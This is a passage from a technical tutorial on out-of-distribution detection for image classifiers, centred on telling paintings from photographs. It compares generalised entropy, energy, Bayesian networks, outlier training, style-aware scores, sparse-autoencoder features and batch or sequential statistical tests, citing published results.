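If the entropies of photographs and paintings overlap too much, an experimenter can change the score, change the model, or judge many images together. Each remedy addresses a different cause of the overlap, and may help with one detection goal but hinder another. For example, a detector that flags more painted dogs is less useful to someone who wants painted dogs accepted.

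| Cause of the overlap | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy gives little weight to slight doubts about many classes | Generalised entropy | Two settings to choose |
| Softmax discards the overall size of the logits | Energy | Almost none if the logits are saved |
| A network trained on few photographs is overconfident | Bayesian network or ensemble | Many predictions per image |
| Training never penalised confidence on unfamiliar images | Training on outliers | Retraining, and a varied set of outliers |
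| A change of style looks like a change of class | Scores that allow for style | Access to the network's features |
| One image gives too little evidence | Testing a batch | No decision about individual images |

### Generalised entropy

Slight doubts about a prediction raise its entropy to only a small fraction of the maximum. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, proposed a score that reacts more strongly to small departures from certainty:

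$$G_\gamma(p) = \sum_{k} p_k^{\gamma}\,(1-p_k)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

The sum covers only the $M$ most likely classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they recommend $\gamma = 0.1$ and $M = 100$.

With two classes and a top probability of 0.999, entropy is only 1% of its maximum, while $G_{0.1}$ is 58% of its maximum. This difference alone can't improve detection. With two classes, both scores rise as the top probability falls, so they rank images identically and have the same AUROC.

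With more than two classes, entropy and generalised entropy can rank predictions differently. Suppose one prediction gives "dog" 0.90, "horse" 0.10 and each of the five other PACS classes about one in a million. Another gives "dog" 0.98 and divides the remaining 0.02 equally among the other six. The first has the higher entropy, 0.33 nats against 0.13, but the second has the higher generalised entropy, 4.07 against 2.83. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the score approaches a count of the classes with nonzero probability. A small $\gamma$ therefore tends to give a higher score when many classes have small probabilities than when two classes share nearly all the probability. This might reduce false alarms for photographs of a rider on a horse, where most of the probability goes to two classes.

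The limit on $M$ prevents very unlikely classes from dominating the sum. At $\gamma = 0.1$, 900 classes with a probability of $10^{-8}$ each would together add about 143 to the score, while no single class can add more than 0.87.

Liu and colleagues tested the score on six networks trained to recognise ImageNet's classes. The unfamiliar images came from four collections of new classes, and the table gives the average AUROC over the four.

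| Network | MSP | Entropy | Generalised entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.0% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 77.4% |
| RepVGG | 78.0% | 79.0% | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0% | 78.8% | 82.8% | 71.3% |
| DeiT | 79.4% | 80.6% | 84.6% | 72.8% |
| Swin | 87.6% | 89.6% | 91.5% | 87.8% |
| ViT | 89.3% | 91.9% | 94.3% | 94.9% |

Generalised entropy beat ordinary entropy on every network, by 2.6 percentage points on average. The gain isn't equally useful at every threshold, since on BiT, FPR95 was 81.0% with generalised entropy and 80.9% with ordinary entropy. Liu and colleagues examined different values of $\gamma$ and $M$ on the test collections, which could favour their score. They then tried two further collections, where generalised entropy led the other scores that need no training data by about one point.

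These tests changed the class but kept the style the same. In the 2026 comparison of 14 scores described earlier, generalised entropy separated renditions of known classes from photographs better than MSP did. It may therefore help to flag any change of source, but it would cause false alarms if the classifier is meant to accept painted dogs. Li and colleagues' objection still applies, because generalised entropy measures uncertainty about the label.

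### Energy

Energy, $E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, depends on the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give the same entropy as −1, −4 and −5, but their energies are −5.07 and 0.93, and the second set's higher energy marks it as less familiar. If unfamiliar images tend to produce small logits for every class, energy can detect them even when one class is far ahead of the others.

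If $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $q$ the top probability, energy splits into two parts:

$$E = -z_{\max} + \log q$$

For a fixed largest logit, spreading the probability over more classes lowers $q$ and therefore the energy. Changing the logits from 5, 2 and 1 to 5, 5 and 1 raises the entropy from 0.27 to 0.74 nats but lowers the energy from −5.07 to −5.70. A detector that uses energy can therefore accept a photograph with two plausible labels that a detector using entropy would flag. It could also accept a painting if the classifier assigns large logits to two classes.

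Energy did worse than entropy on five of the six networks in the table, and recent comparisons show that its performance depends heavily on the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) tested energy on eight collections of new classes and found an average AUROC of 87.1% with a ResNet-50 but 70.8% with a ViT-B/16. With the ViT, energy barely separated ImageNet photographs from handwritten digits (AUROC 52.7%).

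Liu and colleagues had also used a ViT-B/16, and averaged 94.9% on their four collections. In the 2026 test, energy scored between 76.5% and 81.2% on three of those collections. The two networks were probably trained differently, so a good result with one set of weights is weak evidence of how another set with the same architecture will perform.

A second 2026 study, *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues), also found that the better score differed between networks. Energy did worse than MSP on a network trained on ImageNet (85.5% against 86.9%) but better on a Swin network trained on CIFAR-100 (89.8% against 84.3%).

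The energy score can be calculated from saved logits with almost no extra compute, so it is worth trying. However, the rendition results described earlier are evidence against using it to accept known subjects in any style, because it ranked renditions as less familiar than new-class photographs even more often than MSP did.

### Bayesian networks and ensembles

An ordinary network has one value for each weight, although many other values might fit the training photographs about as well. A Bayesian neural network instead learns a probability distribution over the weights, starting from a prior distribution chosen before training. To classify an image, it draws many sets of weights from the learned distribution and averages the resulting class probabilities, as in an ensemble.

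This should help most when training data are scarce, because the weights are then less certain. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) compared Bayesian and ordinary networks trained on at most 5,000 images. For each training set, they used four collections of unfamiliar images, mostly of new classes. The table gives average AUROCs.

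| Training images | Ordinary network, entropy | Bayesian, entropy | Bayesian, disagreement | Bayesian, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 digits | 46.8% | 85.8% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| 1,000 digits | 73.3% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 93.5% |
| 5,000 digits | 79.4% | 95.6% | 95.3% | 96.4% |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 90.5% | 91.2% | 68.7% | 92.6% |

For the last column, they averaged each class's logit over the sampled networks and used the largest average as the score. This score beat the entropy of the averaged probabilities in all four rows, though not on every collection. After training on 500 digits, for example, entropy separated printed letters better (85.7% against 79.4%).

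Part of the Bayesian advantage with 500 digits could come from better classification, since the Bayesian network labelled 92.6% of digits correctly and the ordinary one 84.2%. With 5,000 digits, the accuracies were 97.9% and 97.0%, but entropy still improved by 16 points, so better classification can't explain much of that gain.

The CIFAR-10 result is more relevant to a small collection of photographs such as PACS. On CIFAR-10, both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the Bayesian version improved entropy-based detection by less than one point. If a pretrained network is fine-tuned on the 1,670 PACS photographs, making it Bayesian will probably bring a gain closer to this than to the gains on digits.

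Disagreement among the sampled networks did badly on CIFAR-10, even though it is supposed to isolate the network's lack of knowledge. Raina and Schmah attribute this to their simple choice of prior. A related study, *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025), measures disagreement in the logits instead. It takes each sampled network's logit for the predicted class, replaces negative values with a tiny positive number, and computes

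$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_m z_m\right)^2}{\sum_m z_m^2} = \frac{M}{1+c^2}$$

where $M$ is the number of sampled networks and $c$ is the standard deviation of the logits divided by their mean. The score equals $M$ if all the logits agree and falls as they spread out, so a low value marks an unfamiliar image. This score and two variants did better than ordinary disagreement in several tests and as well in the others, but they only matched predictive entropy.

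Both studies drew 500 sets of weights per image. In the small-training-set study, scoring took 0.03 to 0.12 seconds with Bayesian methods and 0.002 to 0.03 seconds with ordinary ones.

An ensemble needs fewer predictions but several full training runs. Averaging five networks improved detection in Mukhoti and colleagues' test on house numbers, even though disagreement among $M$ networks cannot exceed $\log M$. None of these experiments used artwork, so it is still unknown whether averaging helps with painted dogs.

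### Training for high entropy on outliers

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for being confident about familiar images and never penalises confidence on anything else. Outlier training adds the missing penalty. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, used it to find unexpected objects on roads. Their network assigns one of 19 classes to every pixel of a street scene. They retrained it to minimise

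$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k\Big]$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the correct class $y$. The second reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes have equal probability, which is also when entropy is highest. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.9.

The outliers came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The researchers removed images that contained any of the street-scene classes, which left 46,751. They mixed 297 randomly chosen outliers into each of four passes through the 2,975 street scenes.

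One test set, Fishyscapes, has unfamiliar objects pasted into street scenes. After retraining, the median entropy, as a fraction of the maximum, was 0.01 for familiar pixels and 0.87 for pixels of unfamiliar objects (about 0.03 and 2.56 nats). On LostAndFound, which has real obstacles on roads, the median for unfamiliar objects rose less, from 0.29 to 0.59. With the threshold set to flag 95% of the obstacle pixels, the share of familiar pixels flagged fell from 35% to 9%. The network's score on its original task, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct regions, fell only from 0.90 to 0.89.

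Chan and colleagues then used a simple linear classifier to remove false alarms, based on the size, shape and uncertainty of each flagged region. Together with outlier training, this reduced missed obstacles from 1,084, the original network's best result, to 308. A detector that computes a single entropy for a whole painting can't use region shape, because it doesn't flag separate regions.

The results depended heavily on the choice of outliers. In an earlier attempt, the researchers used unlabelled objects from the street scenes themselves as outliers. This improved detection of similar objects, but the AUROC on LostAndFound fell by five points to 88% because the entropy of many familiar pixels also rose. They concluded that these outliers were not diverse enough.

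The road result probably would not carry over to paintings. The COCO outliers were photographs of other objects, so the network learned to make uncertain predictions for new subjects, not for paint. A similar method might help a classifier detect photographed violins without changing its predictions for painted dogs. Using paintings as outliers would address paint directly, but the classifier would become a detector of paintings and learn not to recognise painted dogs. In Li and colleagues' test, outlier training made the classifier less accurate on familiar classes whose appearance had changed, even though the outliers included no paintings.

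A fairer experiment would use cartoons and sketches as the training outliers and keep all the paintings for testing. If entropy rose on the paintings, the training would have generalised to a new style. The experimenter would still have to report accuracy on painted dogs, because the training could raise the detection rate but lower that accuracy.

### Accepting a new style but not a new class

Someone who wants to accept painted dogs and reject violins needs a score that ignores style. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposed one such score, SEM, which compares how unusual an image's features are with how unusual its style is:

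$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log \frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)} = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

Here $x$ is the list of features from the network's last layers, which reflect both subject and style. The style features $x_n$ are the mean and standard deviation, across the image, of each output of the first layer, which responds to simple patterns such as edges and colours. SEM estimates both densities from the training images with mixtures of bell-shaped distributions.

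If subject and style are independent, subtracting the second term leaves only the density of the subject. The invented values below show the ideal case.

| Image | $\log p(x)$ | $\log p(x_n)$ | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed dog | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Painted dog | −18 | −12 | −6 |
| Photographed violin | −20 | −4 | −16 |
| Painted violin | −28 | −12 | −16 |

Judged by $\log p(x)$ alone, the painted dog looks almost as unfamiliar as the photographed violin. SEM gives both dogs the same score. In real images, the effect of style won't cancel exactly, because subjects and styles are related. For example, violins are usually brown, and many paintings of dogs are hunting scenes.

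One test trained the network on MNIST digits and also counted digits from two other sources as familiar. SEM separated all these digits from two similar-looking collections of new classes with an average AUROC of 88.5%, compared with 36.1% for MSP. Another test trained the network on CIFAR-10 and also counted corrupted CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes as familiar. SEM's gain over MSP on similar-looking new classes was smaller in this test, from 71.6% to 75.7%. None of the tests used artwork.

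The correction for style explains only part of the improvement. In the digit test, the density of the last-layer features alone reached an AUROC of 87.3% on the similar-looking classes, and subtracting the style term added little more than one point. The subtraction helped more on classes that looked very different, raising the AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%. Extra training that made the style features of familiar digits more alike also contributed to the improvement.

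SEM can do much worse when there is no change of style to ignore. When only ordinary MNIST digits counted as familiar, SEM separated them from pictures of textures with an AUROC of 77.3%, while MSP reached 99.3%. The style density $p(x_n)$ alone reached at least 99.8% on all six unfamiliar collections in that test. It may therefore be a better starting point than SEM for flagging any change of source, although photographs vary far more in style than white digits on a black background.

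#### Learning the difference from incoming images

Lee and colleagues take a different approach with DART, which adapts to unlabelled images as they arrive. It tracks two prototypes, one for the average features of known classes and one for unknown classes. If $d_{\text{known}}$ and $d_{\text{unknown}}$ are an image's distances to these prototypes, its score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{known}}}{d_{\text{known}} + d_{\text{unknown}}}$$

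An image at a distance of 2 from the known prototype and 6 from the unknown one scores 0.75. A higher score means the image is more familiar.

1. Split the first batch into two groups by MSP, using a rule that makes the groups' average scores as distinct as possible, and average the features of each group to get the prototypes.
2. Score the next batch by distance to the prototypes, split it again, and remove images far from their assigned prototype.
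3. Move each prototype towards the average of its new group, and check from time to time whether the two have swapped places.
4. Repeat this at several layers and average the scores.

The method doesn't retrain the classifier or need its training data. The main tests applied the same corruption, such as blur or snow, to images of both known and unknown classes, much like comparing painted dogs with painted violins. With ImageNet as the familiar collection, the method's average AUROC over 15 corruptions was 89.1%, compared with 72.8% for MSP and 76.2% for energy. Its AUROC on uncorrupted photographs was 96.1%.

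The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, DART had an AUROC of 77.7%, while another method that adapts during use had 83.6%. On ImageNet-O, the set of new-class images selected to fool classifiers, DART had an AUROC of only 66.6% after corruption.

The test batches contained equal numbers of known and unknown classes, which made it easier to find two groups. Lee and colleagues report that the method can work with as few as 1% unknown classes, but only after a suitable start. Mixing all five collections of unknown classes in each batch reduced the AUROC to 68.1%.

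DART has no published result on artwork. It always divides a batch into two groups, even if the batch contains no unknown classes. If a batch mixes photographed and painted dogs, DART might separate the photographs from the paintings and treat one group as unknown. An experimenter should test this case before using DART to accept painted dogs.

### Using the network's intermediate layers

Karmacharya and colleagues designed their method, SAID, to flag both new classes and changes of style. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's output from a limited number of active features. The researchers trained one autoencoder for each selected layer of an image classifier. For the ViT, each autoencoder had 2,048 features, of which only 128 or 384, depending on the layer, could be active for a given image.

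For each class and layer, SAID stores the average feature list of the training photographs. When the classifier labels a new image "dog", SAID compares the image's features with the average for dogs at each layer:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{v_l(x)\cdot \mu_{\text{dog},l}}{\|v_l(x)\|\,\|\mu_{\text{dog},l}\|}$$

Here $L$ is the set of layers, $v_l(x)$ the image's feature list at layer $l$, and $\mu_{\text{dog},l}$ the average list for dogs. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of the features and ignores their overall size. A low score marks an image as unfamiliar, so SAID can flag a painting that the classifier confidently labels "dog" if its features differ from those of photographed dogs.

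On the eight collections of new classes, SAID's average AUROC with the ViT was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the best competitor. With a ResNet-50, its lead was only 0.3 points. SAID also had the best average on three collections with changes of style or image quality, including ImageNet-R, which contains artwork and other renditions.

Early layers were best at separating digitally corrupted photographs from ordinary ones, while the final layer was best at separating renditions. The earlier layers might therefore help less with detecting paintings than with detecting blur or noise.

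The features can also help diagnose errors. Karmacharya and colleagues gave an AI model the images that most activated each feature and had it describe what they had in common, such as "white and brown dogs". The model then judged whether these descriptions fitted new images. The descriptions fitted familiar images more often than images with a new class or style. If the classifier labels a painted dog "horse" and the features for grass and brown fur are active, those features are good candidates for the tests with altered images described earlier, because the descriptions alone don't prove what caused the mistake.

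SAID requires training several autoencoders, which takes considerable computing power, and it needs the classifier's internal outputs. It also conflicts with the goal of accepting painted dogs, because it treats a change of style as a reason to flag an image.

### Testing a batch of images

Sometimes a user only needs to know whether the source of the images has changed, for example because a museum's photo archive has started sending scans of paintings. The user can detect such a change by averaging the entropies of many images, even when the two histograms overlap heavily.

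In the invented table of 1,000 photographs and 1,000 paintings, the bin midpoints give mean entropies of 0.31 nats for photographs and 0.68 for paintings, with standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.56. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a single-image threshold detects only about 23% of the paintings. The mean entropy of $n$ independent images has a standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$ times smaller than that of a single image. For batches of 50, that is about 0.051 for photographs and 0.079 for paintings.

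If the batch means follow a normal distribution, a threshold of

$$0.308 + 1.645 \times 0.051 \approx 0.39$$

gives 5% false alarms. The mean for a batch of paintings is more than 3.6 of its own standard deviations above this threshold, so the test detects such a batch over 99% of the time. The approximation isn't exact, because a few photographs have very high entropies, and the true false-alarm rate would be nearer 6%. With enough held-out photographs, the experimenter can avoid the approximation by drawing many random batches of 50 and using the mean that 95% of them don't exceed.

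Mixed batches are much harder to detect. If a share $\pi$ of the images are paintings, the expected mean is only $0.31 + 0.37\pi$. Keeping the same threshold gives the following detection rates.

| Paintings in a batch of 50 | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | Over 99% |
| 25 | 94% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 1 | 7% |

A batch would need about 1,060 images to be detected 95% of the time if 10% of them were paintings, and about 17 if all of them were. When paintings are rare, the required number grows roughly in proportion to $1/\pi^2$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of paintings in the batch.

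The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, but fifty photographs taken in the same dark room may all have high entropies. If the correlation between their entropies were only 0.1, the variance of the batch mean would be almost six times as large, and the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 25%. A change in subjects can also cause false alarms. If photographs of houses have higher entropies than photographs of dogs, a batch of mostly houses may be flagged even though the style hasn't changed.

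#### Comparing the whole distribution

A batch can have an ordinary mean but an unusual mixture of very low and very high entropies. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect this. For every entropy $h$, it compares the share of the batch at or below $h$ with the share of held-out photographs at or below $h$, and takes the largest difference:

$$D_{\text{KS}} = \max_h \left|F_{\text{batch}}(h) - F_{\text{photo}}(h)\right|$$

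Sun and Lampert's KS(conf) test (2019) applies this comparison to the top-class probabilities in a batch. Using entropies instead requires no other change.

In the invented table, 70% of photographs but 35% of paintings have entropies below 0.25, a difference of 0.35. For a batch of 50 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the difference must exceed about 0.19, so the KS test would usually detect a batch of paintings. If half the images are paintings, the expected difference falls to 0.175, and the test misses many batches that the mean entropy would detect. The KS test is therefore more useful when the experimenter doesn't know whether unfamiliar images will raise or lower the entropy.

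#### Testing images as they arrive

With a fixed batch size, the user has to wait for the batch to fill, and repeatedly checking a growing batch increases the chance of a false alarm. A sequential test allows a check after every image. One such test works like a fair betting game. The player starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each image by a number that depends on the image's entropy. The multipliers must average 1 for photographs, so the player expects no profit while the images are still photographs. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

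The last column of the invented table, paintings per photograph, gives suitable multipliers: 0.5, 1.15, 2, 3.6 and 6. For photographs, they average

$$0.70(0.5) + 0.13(1.15) + 0.10(2) + 0.05(3.6) + 0.02(6) = 1$$

For paintings, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.36 per image on average, so reaching $\log 20 = 3.0$ takes about eight or nine paintings. If only 10% of the incoming images are paintings, the test takes about 590 images even with the best multipliers for that mixture. In practice, the experimenter doesn't know the entropies of future unfamiliar images, so the test has to learn its multipliers from earlier images and will take longer.

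A long run of photographs can also delay the alarm. With these multipliers, the wealth shrinks by about a quarter per photograph, so if paintings arrived after a thousand photographs, it would take a long time to recover. Resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1 solves this, but the 5% limit then no longer covers the whole stream. The user has to choose the alarm level based on how often false alarms are acceptable, such as once in 10,000 photographs.

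### Estimating lost accuracy from a batch

A batch test can show that the source has probably changed without showing how many labels are wrong. If the predicted probabilities were correct on average, the mean top-class probability of a batch would equal its expected accuracy, but they often aren't for unfamiliar images. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had a mean top-class probability of 92% on printed letters, although none of its digit labels could be right.

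Estimates can be more useful when the classes stay the same. Suppose the classifier labels 99%, 95%, 85%, 60% and 60% of photographs correctly in the five entropy bins of the invented table. Its overall accuracy on photographs is then 94%. Applying the same rates to the paintings' histogram predicts an accuracy of

$$0.35(0.99) + 0.15(0.95) + 0.20(0.85) + 0.18(0.60) + 0.12(0.60) = 0.84$$

This estimate shows a drop in accuracy of about ten percentage points without using any labels for the paintings. But in the earlier invented counts, the classifier labelled only 320 of the 350 lowest-entropy paintings correctly, or 91% instead of 99%. Even if the other four rates were right, the true accuracy would be 81%. The estimate misses the extra confident mistakes because it assumes that paintings are classified as accurately as photographs with the same entropy.

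A small labelled sample can be used to check the estimate. With 100 randomly chosen paintings and a true accuracy of 81%, the standard error is about four percentage points. A sample of that size cannot reliably distinguish 81% from 84%, but it can reveal a failure like the one on printed letters.
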